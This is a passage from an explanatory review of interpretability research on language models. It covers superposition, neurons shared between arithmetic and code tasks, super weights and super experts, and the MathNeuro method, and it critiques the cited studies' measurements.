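This works because the overlapping features are in the residual stream, not among the neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda, according to which superposition among neurons does imply polysemanticity. If a layer of 100 neurons represents 101 features, and each feature activates at least one neuron, then at least two features must activate the same one. That neuron might still not be polysemantic in the strict sense, because the two features could be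 related, like two breeds of dog.

Neuron responses alone can't show whether a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't give the number of features or the angles between them.

### Whether different models mix the same things

If mixing came only from random starting weights, separately trained models should mix different features. In Lecomte and colleagues' network with 256 features and 256 units, about 64 of the 32,640 possible pairs of features share a unit. A second network with a different random start would also have about 64 such pairs, but the two networks would have only 0.12 pairs in common on average.

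Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for common pairs in two small language models, GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each, and an automatic description of every feature. They then selected pairs of features that met three conditions:

- The directions of the two features had an overlap (cosine similarity) above 0.4.
- Their descriptions had a similarity below 0.2, so the features seemed unrelated.
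- A pair with similar descriptions existed in the other model.

This gave 459,229 pairs. One combination that Gong and colleagues found in more than two models was locations with data types in programming languages.

They also asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, whether the features in each pair had a less obvious connection. At least one model found a plausible connection for 27.7% of the pairs. In a second test, GPT-5-mini compared 3,800 of the strongly overlapping pairs with pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Overlapping features thus seem slightly more related than their descriptions suggest. In a possible example from Gong and colleagues, a feature for Beethoven overlaps with one for frustration or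 suffering, perhaps because texts about him often mention his deafness.

They conclude that their results challenge theories that treat polysemanticity as an incidental by-product of training. The overlaps are too large for random packing. In GPT-2-Small, which has 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036, less than a tenth of the threshold of 0.4. A natural explanation is that both models learned from large collections of English text in which the same topics occur together. This would also fit the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where the arrangement of features depended on which ones occurred together.

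But the number of matching pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many would match by chance. A single autoencoder of this size has more than 500 million possible pairs, and Gong and colleagues used autoencoders from every layer. The condition for a match was also loose enough that one broad feature could match many others. Some pairs may look unrelated only because an automatic description is wrong. Two directions in an autoencoder can also overlap without sharing a particular neuron or weight in the model.

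Random starting weights are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of mixing, but they could still cause some of it. A more informative measure would be the share of one model's mixed pairs that recur in the other, compared with the share expected by chance.

### How much each cause contributes

Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained language model comes from superposition, how much from features that are merely rotated away from the neurons, and how much from collisions at the start of training. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and whether the finished network contains enough information to tell.

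Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they have to estimate the directions, and different methods can give different answers. In the two-by-two layer, we knew the directions were at right angles because we had chosen them. Some neurons also only appear to mix features. Ait Hou and Hwa note that earlier studies of polysemanticity, including the work on incidental causes, did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word. Those studies would therefore count a neuron that simply detects the word "bank" as polysemantic.

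Training the same model several times on the same text, from different random starting weights, would help distinguish some of the reasons features share neurons. Pairs that share neurons in only one run would suggest chance, while pairs that recur across runs would suggest an effect of the data or the task. This would not isolate superposition, because chance may also partly determine which features share neurons when a network has more features than neurons.

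*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes an experiment that could help show whether a neuron represents two features by accident or because the network is crowded. The experimenter copies the neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and resumes training. If the sharing was an accident, each copy might take over one feature. In a crowded network, the added neuron might come to represent a third feature instead. The proposal is for toy networks. In a language model, other neurons might also change during the extra training, so the experiment would need a comparison run without the added copy.

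## Skills that share weights because they share a computation

In shared computation, several skills use the same operation, so they share the weights that perform it. For example, a model might use the same weights to add two numbers when it works out how often a loop runs in a program and when it calculates a price in a word problem. These weights are not polysemantic, because they perform the same operation for both skills rather than two unrelated ones.

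If a set of weights only performs addition, removing it should harm only tasks that need addition. If superposition had instead packed unrelated skills into those weights at random, the damage would not depend on whether a task needs addition. A description of the shared computation must be narrow enough to make predictions like this. "Processing text" also describes something both skills need, but it is too broad because it fits every weight in the model.

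### Operations that both skills need

A short story about pencils and a short program can require the same operations, line by line:

| Word problem | Program | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 12 pencils and buys 8 more. | `x = 12 + 8` | add |
| She gives half of them away. | `x = x // 2` | look up the current value, halve it and store the result |
| If she has fewer than 15 left, she buys 5. | `if x < 15: x = x + 5` | compare, and act only if the condition holds |

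Arithmetic is the most obvious shared operation. Another is tracking variables, such as updating the number of Ana's pencils, or `x`, from 20 to 10 after the second line. A model that adds perfectly could still get 25 here by adding the last 5 to the old value of 20. A third shared operation is following steps in order and skipping those whose condition fails.

Most of the evidence for shared computation is about arithmetic, because it is the easiest of these skills to study. An experimenter can write the same sum in many ways and limit the answer to one token.

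### An adding mechanism with several users

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a research summary from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers. The model uses this mechanism both for plain sums such as 7 + 9 and for questions about days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

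The model represents a number by its position on several circles. Each circle has a period, and the position on it gives the remainder after division by that period. On the circle with period 10, for example, 23 and 45 are at 3 and 5. The mechanism adds the two positions on each circle separately:

| Period | Position of 23 | Position of 45 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
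| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 23 | 45 | 68 |

Goodfire's researchers suspect that the small circles distinguish nearby numbers, because large circles are imprecise and make 68 hard to tell from 67 or 69. This would explain why the other circles are needed even though the last one seems sufficient.

Individual neurons fired in very similar patterns across four tasks. To test whether the model uses the adding mechanism, the researchers changed the mechanism's output while the model was working out which month comes sixteen months after August, and the model's answer changed too. But they had to push the activations to many times their natural size, so they call their account incomplete. They also don't name programming among the tasks they tested. A language model can evidently reuse its adding mechanism for different subjects, but it might use a separate one for programs.

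### The same calculation in three formats

Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models, with about one, three and eight billion weights, the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The calculations covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division. For each operation and format, they chose about 200 prompts that the model answered correctly, half to find the important neurons and half to test them. Division had fewer usable prompts, so the researchers treat the division results with caution.

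They looked only at the final token, from which the model produces its answer, and in the largest model only at layer 16 and later. To choose the layers, they trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the residual stream after each layer. In the largest model, the classifier first exceeded 50% accuracy at layer 19 in all three formats.

To find the important neurons, they began with attribution patching, a cheap estimate of what activation patching would show:

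$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{other}} - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt, and $a_{\text{other}}$ is its activation on a prompt with a different answer. The measure $m$ rises when the right answer loses probability or the other prompt's answer gains it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.0 on "23 + 45 =" and 1.0 on "31 + 16 =", and the gradient is $-0.1$. The estimated effect is then $(1.0 - 4.0) \times (-0.1) = 0.3$.

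A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons at once, whereas patching the neurons from layer 16 onwards one at a time would take 229,376 runs per prompt in the largest model. The gradient-based estimate is exact only if $m$ changes linearly with the neuron's activation. If the later layers react only when this neuron's activation falls below 2, the gradient at 4.0 is zero and the estimate misses the neuron's effect.

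Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons by their average estimated effect plus one standard deviation, then individually patched the top 2,000 in each layer. They say this ranking favours neurons with strong and consistent effects, but adding the standard deviation favours inconsistent ones. A neuron with an average effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would outrank one with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They probably missed few important neurons, though, because they patched so many candidates.

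The overlap between the three formats' lists of top neurons is the number of neurons in all three divided by the number in at least one. It was greatest with lists of about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer. The most important neurons were thus more likely than lower-ranked ones to serve every format.

For addition, the largest model had 784 neurons shared by all three formats. If they come from lists of 200 neurons per format in each of 16 layers, the formats share about a quarter of each list. Three equally long random lists per layer would be expected to share fewer than one neuron in total across the 16 layers.

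Two further experiments tested whether the model depends on the shared neurons. In the keep-only test, Naganna and colleagues left the shared neurons intact and replaced the activations of all other neurons from layer 16 onwards with averages. With about 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, the model did nearly as well on addition and subtraction as it did intact. Multiplication and division improved more gradually as the set grew. Keeping random sets of the same size gave much worse results. In the knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons' activations, and performance fell quickly. Replacing random sets of the same size caused little damage.

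"Did nearly as well" here refers to a score called faithfulness, which is not the same as accuracy. Let $n$ be the score (logit) that the model gives the right answer, divided by the highest score it gives any token. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{n_{\text{kept}} - n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{good}} - n_{\text{bad}}}$$

where $n_{\text{good}}$ comes from the intact model and $n_{\text{bad}}$ from one in which averages replace all neurons and attention heads. If $n_{\text{good}} = 1$, $n_{\text{bad}} = 0.4$ and $n_{\text{kept}} = 0.94$, faithfulness is $0.54/0.6 = 0.9$. Yet some other token scores higher than the right answer, so the model would get the sum wrong. The comparison with random neurons is not affected by this problem, because both sets had the same measure.

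### What the shared neurons respond to

The shared neurons might still do different things in different formats. To check, Naganna and colleagues used a method from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, or heuristics. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

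Several such rules can single out one answer. For "226 − 68 =", that neuron favours the numbers from 150 to 180. If a second neuron favours numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 have support from both. A third neuron that favours numbers with remainder 2 after division by 3 would settle on 158. (The second and third neurons are invented.)

To label a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues list the prompts that activate it most and compare them with the prompts that fit a given rule. If the match exceeds 0.6, the neuron gets that label. They could label 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so two skills that both need addition would have more neurons in common than a skill that adds and one that multiplies.

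A neuron that takes part in a shared computation can still be polysemantic. For example, one neuron might respond both to results between 150 and 180 and to any sum whose first number ends in 7. If the model uses this neuron for arithmetic written in symbols, in Python and as word problems, all three formats share a neuron that responds to two unrelated properties.

In the largest model, 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition in symbols had at least one label. The shared neurons had 2,304 labels in total, so the labeled ones averaged almost four each, if both counts cover the same neurons. But a neuron can have several labels and still detect only one thing. For example, a neuron that fires on results from 150 to 159 fits both a range and a digit pattern ("15" followed by any digit).

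The labels agreed only partly across formats. On average over the four operations, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. When Naganna and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels among neurons, the average was under 3%. Requiring identical labels is also a strict standard for a neuron with four labels, because a match of 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another counts as a difference.

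Their more lenient measure gives each neuron credit for the labels that two formats share. It averaged 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is much higher than 30.6%, but chance agreement is also higher by this measure. For multiplication, the real labels scored 0.76 and shuffled labels still scored 0.57, presumably because a few labels fit most of the neurons. The shared neurons therefore behave similarly across formats, but not identically.

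### Repairing a failed calculation

Language models sometimes solve a calculation in one format and fail it in another. The largest model that Naganna and colleagues tested solved 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% as word problems. For each pair of formats, they took up to 600 calculations that the model solved in one format but not the other. They then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, changing nothing else.

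The main results are for failures on problems written in symbols. Copying activations from either Python or word problems repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, but the results with Python were more variable. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost nothing.

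They conclude that the failures come mostly from wrong activations in the shared neurons, not from the use of different neurons. But the repairs have a simpler possible explanation. Nearly four-fifths of the labels for addition in symbols describe the result, not the numbers being added. Copying the activations of such neurons from a run that reached 158 may just copy that answer, without restoring any calculation.

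Even so, the repairs support part of the case for shared computation, because the copying works only if the activations mean much the same in both formats. They are weaker evidence of why the first attempt failed. A better test would copy activations only from neurons that carry information about the numbers being added, then check whether the model works out the answer. Naganna and colleagues also describe a control that uses activations from runs on different numbers, but they discuss only the control with random neurons. If the model gave the other run's answer in the different-numbers control, that would confirm that the copying transfers answers.

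A model probably reads the question differently depending on its format. Naganna and colleagues cite work by Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) on a small set of attention connections that carry the numbers to the final token. These connections were enough for direct arithmetic but failed on word problems and code. A model could therefore read a program and a word problem in different ways and then use the same neurons to calculate.

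The main limit of these experiments as evidence on whether programming and mathematics share weights is that the "code" was arithmetic written in Python. The model did not have to design a program, use a loop or find a bug. If the weights that Kim and colleagues removed included neurons like these, that could explain lost points on word problems and on programs that calculate, but not failures on programs that only sort names. The experiments also used small whole numbers and base models, which have had no training to follow instructions.

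### Neurons that different kinds of task have in common

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Eight tasks were about language, nine about physical objects and nine about people's feelings and relationships. The other 20 involved formal reasoning: nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on code and simple algorithms.

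Each code task was to give the output of a short Python function. One program multiplied its input by 4, stored the result and added 3. Others ran a loop, swapped two variables or picked an item from a list. These tasks are closer to programming than a sum written in Python is, but they test reading programs, whereas HumanEval tests writing them.

Han and colleagues used pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They applied attribution patching to these pairs to find the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one.

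The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain, such as formal reasoning, and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because all the lists for a given model are the same length, this means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons, and two in different domains share about 6%. Two random lists would have an overlap of only 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

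Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by disrupting the important neurons for one task while the model performed another. For example, they could run the model on "86 + 15 =" but give the neurons for a Python loop the activations they have on "86 + 16 =". Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

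Replacing a neuron's activation with the one for the twin problem does more damage than removing the neuron, because it pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activations of neurons important to one formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points, and lowered accuracy on tasks in other domains by 0.7 points. Zeroing still hurt formal tasks more than tasks in other domains, but the models could evidently do most formal tasks without the neurons most important to another formal task.

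### How much of the overlap connects arithmetic and code

Tasks can share a computation even though about 77% of the important neurons differ between two tasks in the same domain, because they can have one operation in common and differ in the rest. A sum and a Python loop may both need addition, but only the loop requires the model to count repetitions. Longer lists of neurons did not make the domains look more distinct. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, so the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of the lists.

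The evidence for arithmetic and code is less exact. Han and colleagues report that such tasks have substantially more neurons in common than tasks from different domains, but they show the overlap between individual tasks only in a diagram, without numbers. The closest figures are for formal reasoning as a whole, where the overlap was 14.2% between formal tasks and 3.1% between formal tasks and others. Disrupting the neurons for a formal task lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 points on non-formal tasks.

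The overlap between arithmetic and code could be well below 14.2%. The 20 formal tasks form 190 pairs, of which 63 pair arithmetic with code and another 63 pair two tasks of the same kind, such as two arithmetic tasks. If the overlap within a kind averaged 30%, the remaining pairs would average only 6.4%. (The 30% is invented.)

Tasks in one domain also have similar vocabulary, so neurons that respond to words might produce some of the overlap. Han and colleagues controlled for this by measuring how similar the prompts were with four methods, from counting common words to comparing whole sentences with a separate language model. They sorted the tasks into four groups by each kind of similarity and compared the groups with the four domains. Grouping by neurons scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while grouping by the best of the four methods scored 0.39.

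They also tested whether being in the same domain still predicted overlap between two tasks after accounting for how similar their prompts were. It did with all four methods, but the estimated effect was 0.14 with the sentence comparison and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the simpler methods, so similar meaning may explain a good part of the overlap.

As a further control, they ran the analysis on GPT-2, which captures the meaning of many of the words but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from reasoning in GPT-2 but hardly distinguished the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary alone did not produce the full pattern there. However, a larger model also represents the meaning of text in more detail, so its better reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

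None of these controls accounts for the type of answer. Most arithmetic tasks and several code tasks end in a number, and Han and colleagues measured the neurons just before the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help the model produce number tokens, whatever the calculation was. Picking an item from a list of fruit would be a useful comparison, because its answer is a word and it needs no calculation. If the neurons for sums mattered for loops that multiply but not for picking a fruit, arithmetic or number tokens would be the likely link. Tracking variables would be a better candidate if those neurons mattered just as much for programs that only swap two words.

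### Code and mathematics in the human brain

Han and colleagues sorted their tasks by the brain network that people would be expected to use for each one. They grouped code with arithmetic and logic because all three seem to draw on the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions active during many kinds of difficult thinking. For code, they rely on Ivanova and colleagues (2020), who found that understanding computer programs depends mainly on these general-purpose regions.

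This makes it less surprising that a language model would use some of the same neurons for code and mathematics, but it is weak evidence of a shared operation. Two tasks can activate the same brain region through different cells. The multiple demand network is active in many other demanding tasks, so its involvement is not evidence of addition or variable tracking in particular. Han and colleagues add that researchers have not tested many of their 46 tasks on people's brains, and that the assignments of those tasks to the four domains are hypotheses.

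### A direction for reasoning in general

Skills could also share something broader than a single operation. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring recall. They took the average activation on each kind of question at the last token and subtracted one from the other:

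$$r = \bar h_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}}$$

The reasoning questions included GSM8K, a version of it in other languages, and exam questions that GPT-4o rated as requiring reasoning. The recall questions included some about well-known people and things and some in Chinese on the humanities. In four models with seven to nine billion weights, one direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning it required.

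Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of $r$ to the residual stream while the models answered reasoning questions. Llama 3 8B improved from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 24.2% to 33.5% on the exam questions that required reasoning. The other three models gained 0.8 to 1.6 points on GSM8K. Moving the activations in the opposite direction usually improved recall. The direction therefore seems to affect how a model approaches a question, though the gains in mathematics were mostly small.

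Hong and colleagues did not test whether adding $r$ improves code, so their experiments provide little evidence about programming. Problems from HumanEval lay near the boundary between reasoning and recall, which they take to mean that programming requires both. Even if the direction did affect programming, this would be a different kind of sharing from a shared mechanism for addition. The direction may act more like a setting that many parts of the model respond to, and those parts could still use different weights for code and mathematics.

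## Weights that almost every skill depends on

General-purpose weights are weights whose removal harms nearly every skill. They might help the model form grammatical sentences, or keep its activations in a range that later layers can handle. If the set that Kim and colleagues chose for programming contained enough of them, removing it would ruin both mathematics and poetry, because both skills depend on these weights.

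Ranking weights by their importance to one task tends to select general-purpose weights, because the ranking adds up effects over every token. Suppose removing weight A raises the loss by 0.01 on every token, whatever the text is about. Over a 1,000-token program, the total increase is 10. Removing weight B raises the loss by 0.1, but only on the program's 30 closing brackets, for a total of 3. A ranking based on code puts A above B, although only B is specific to code.

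### A single weight that can ruin a model

The most extreme known case is one number. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest others:

| Weights removed | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
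|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest others | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Guessing would score about 29% on these tests, so the model lost most of its ability. The super weight is one entry in the value vector of one neuron in an early layer. It multiplies the neuron's unusually large activation, producing an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream. That value stays there through the remaining layers, whatever the prompt.

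Removing the super weight shrinks the enormous activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without the weight, the model gives very common words a higher probability. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

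Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights for each model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In Meta-Llama-3-8B, zeroing three weights lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 80.8% to 25.1%, the level expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B, accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5% even though perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, so a model can evidently still choose among fixed answers when it can no longer write coherent text.

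Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and saw no effect. This is weak evidence that those models lack super weights, because Yu and colleagues had already found that most large weights matter little. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for spikes in activations, a method the replication did not use on these five models.

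Super weights do not seem to depend on the topic of the text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 Wikipedia passages that Subramanian and colleagues tested. They did not test code or mathematics.

### Outliers that code and mathematics share

Better evidence about code and mathematics comes from mixture-of-experts models. These replace each MLP block with many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of experts produce the same kind of enormous activation as a super weight. The same experts produced these activations on web text, on GSM8K's math problems and on HumanEval's coding problems.

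They then removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers:

| Test | Intact | 10 super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4 | 0.0 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 5.1 | 72.6 |

The model's science score fell along with its programming and mathematics scores, so the damage was not specific to those two skills. Tests of programming and mathematics alone would have shown much the same joint loss as in the Coding Spot study, and might have suggested a special link between them. The model scored 5% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give any usable answer. Yet its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so the damage showed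 mainly when the model had to write long answers.

Su and colleagues report that mathematics suffers most when they remove super experts. That depends partly on how they measure the loss. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they removed three experts and divided each drop by the original score. The last column below divides it by the part of the original score that exceeds guessing:

| Test | Before | After | Share of score lost | Share above guessing lost |
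|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.6 | 42.4 | 53% | 53% |
| HellaSwag | 59.6 | 39.3 | 34% | 59% |
| MMLU | 77.8 | 56.0 | 28% | 41% |
| WinoGrande | 70.6 | 62.1 | 12% | 41% |

After this correction, mathematics no longer stands out. A larger raw drop on GSM8K than on multiple-choice tests could therefore come from damage to something that every skill needs.

None of these three studies checked whether a set of weights chosen for code contains such outliers. The smallest cut by Kim and colleagues probably did not include all the super weights of Llama 3.1 8B, if that model has any, because the model still solved 33 HumanEval problems, which a model that writes gibberish could not do. Their cut of 0.25% is more likely to have included them all, since it lowered scores on several general tests almost to the level of guessing.

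It is also unclear whether a gradient-based score like theirs would find a super weight. Yu and colleagues found that making super weights somewhat larger changed accuracy very little, so their gradients may be small even though removing one severely damages the model. An experimenter could settle this for Llama 3.1 8B by locating its super weights from their activation spikes, restoring them after the cut and retesting both skills. General-purpose weights with milder effects would be harder to identify this way.

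### Subtracting the weights that reading needs

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried to exclude general-purpose weights before testing a set. Their method, MathNeuro, starts from a score called Wanda, which *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced to find weights that a model can do without:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

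Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input coordinate $j$ to output $i$, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm of that coordinate, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the tokens of a text. If the coordinate takes the values 3, 0 and 4 on three tokens, its norm is 5, and a weight of 0.1 has a score of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A weight of 1 whose input is 0.1 on each token has a score of only 0.17. The score needs no gradients, so it takes little compute.

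Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. Christ and colleagues instead removed those with the highest scores on GSM8K, which destroyed the models' reading comprehension and general knowledge as well as their mathematics. The formula helps explain why. The factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for every text, so a large weight whose input is often large scores highly on mathematics, reading and anything else. A super weight should also score highly on every text, since it is large and multiplies an unusually large activation.

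MathNeuro therefore makes two lists for each layer, the top $K$ per cent of weights for mathematics and the top $K$ per cent for a contrast task. It keeps only the weights that are on the mathematics list and not on the other:

$$T_{\text{math}} = \text{Top}_K(\text{math}) \setminus \text{Top}_K(\text{contrast})$$

The contrast task was either RACE, a reading comprehension test, or MMLU. Christ and colleagues applied the method to five models with about one to eight billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B. They scored weights on 500 examples from each dataset and repeated the procedure five times with different examples.

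Removing the weights that remained after subtraction still destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics, while scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when the same number of weights was removed at random. In Llama 3.2 1B, the remaining weights made up 1.51% of the model with MMLU as the contrast task and 1.84% with RACE, and nearly all of its mathematical performance depended on them. These weights were spread about evenly across the layers. Lists made from two different samples of 100 or more examples shared roughly 95% of their weights.

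The comparison with random removal is essential, because removing nearly 2% of a small model's weights does some harm wherever they are. In a replication on Llama 3.2 1B, *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* reports that the RACE score fell by 13.7% at $K = 15$, the setting that Christ and colleagues used. The intact model scored only 37.9% and guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about two-fifths of its score above guessing. The separation was much cleaner at $K = 1$, where the model lost 96% of its GSM8K score and only about 6% of its RACE score above guessing.

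Removing far fewer than 1.5% of the weights can also hurt performance. With $K = 0.1$, the replication removed about 254,000 weights, roughly 0.02% of the model, and the GSM8K score still fell by 81.5%.

The subtraction can also discard weights that matter a great deal for mathematics. Suppose that two weights read the same input, whose norm is 10 on mathematics and 8 on reading, and that a score of 4.5 is enough to make either list. (The figures are invented.)

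| Weight | Score on mathematics | Score on reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | math-specific |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 7.2 | on both lists, so excluded |

The larger weight contributes more to mathematics, but only the smaller one counts as math-specific. If the lists required a score of 8, the larger weight would be math-specific and the smaller one would be on neither list. Christ and colleagues tried eight values of $K$ and reported the one that worked best for each model.

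### Making the selected weights larger

If the selected weights carry out mathematics, strengthening them might improve the model's mathematical performance. Christ and colleagues multiplied them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the eight-billion-weight model. GSM8K scores rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4 to 17%. Scores on MATH, a set of harder problems, had a relative gain of 5 to 35%. RACE and MMLU scores hardly changed.

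These gains are weaker evidence than the effects of removal. The GSM8K test had only 200 problems, so a gain of 3 to 6 points means 6 to 12 more correct answers. The researchers also searched for the factor and the value of $K$ that gave the best results, and enlarging random weights sometimes helped too. The replication in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* found gains of up to 9.7% for the smallest model in English, but changes of only −1.4% to +2.4% for two larger ones.

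Enlarging the selected weights improved answers mostly by correcting arithmetic, not by improving reasoning, which suggests that some of these weights help with arithmetic. In one problem about a bakery, the model had correctly worked out three costs but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 734. With the weights enlarged, it wrote the same steps and got the correct total, 694. The model might need the same weights to write programs that calculate.

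### What "math-specific" leaves open

In MathNeuro, "math-specific" means that a weight is on the mathematics list and absent from the contrast list. It does not mean that no other skill needs the weight. Consider five weights and three lists (an invented example):

| Weight | Top for mathematics | Top for reading | Top for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
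| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | no | yes |

Subtracting the reading list from the mathematics list leaves B, C and D. An experimenter could remove these three weights, find that the model fails at mathematics but can still read, and call them math-specific. But B and C are also among the four top weights for code. By the same method, the experimenter would call B, C and E code-specific, so B and C would be labeled specific to both skills. Subtracting both the reading and code lists from the mathematics list would leave only D.

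Christ and colleagues did not include code in their contrast list, except for whatever the computer science questions in MMLU contributed. None of the eight further tests they gave the damaged models covered code either. The models failed the three mathematical tests but mostly kept their performance on the other five, which covered ordinary language and common sense. We would see these results whether the selected weights served mathematics alone or served mathematics and programming equally.

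The results count against the explanation that the Coding Spot result arose because mathematics depends only on weights that every skill needs. If it did, one could not remove mathematics and leave reading mostly intact. The models also failed MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, which is evidence that the selected weights are not just the ones needed for long answers, which GSM8K requires and the reading test does not. A fuller check would add long answers without mathematics, such as summaries or stories.

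Applying MathNeuro with code as a contrast task would directly test whether mathematics depends on weights that code does not need. The method would select the weights that are important for mathematics but not for code. If removing them still ruined performance on GSM8K and left HumanEval scores intact, mathematics would depend on some weights that code does not need. If GSM8K performance held up, the weights essential to mathematics would probably be among those that code also uses.

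### The same method in four languages

Mathematics in different languages provides a yardstick for how much two lists should overlap. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* applied MathNeuro to English, German, French and Hindi, using machine translations of the same datasets. The study covered three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B with $K = 1$, where overlap again means the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

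| Lists compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| German and French | 37.9% |
| English and French | 23.3% |
| English and German | 22.2% |
| English and Hindi | 16.2% |
| Random lists | 0.5% |

The overlap was strongest in the middle layers. English had the longest list, which lowers its overlap with the others because weights found only on the English list count in the denominator. Differences in script and in how the model splits words into tokens may also matter for Hindi.

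The random baseline is too low to be a fair comparison. It assumes every weight is equally likely to make a list, but a weight's score is its size multiplied by activations, and its size is the same for every list. A tiny weight is unlikely to score highly in any language, so even lists for unrelated tasks should overlap by more than 0.5%. Comparing mathematics in German with, say, history in French would show how much of the overlap is due to mathematics.

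Still, the same school problems in two languages gave lists that mostly differed. A similarly small overlap between code and mathematics would therefore not mean that the two skills rely on different operations.

The study also removed random portions of each list. Performance fell roughly in proportion to the portion removed, so mathematics did not depend on just a few weights. Removing a super weight has a very different effect, so this result fits the idea that subtracting the contrast list removes such outliers.

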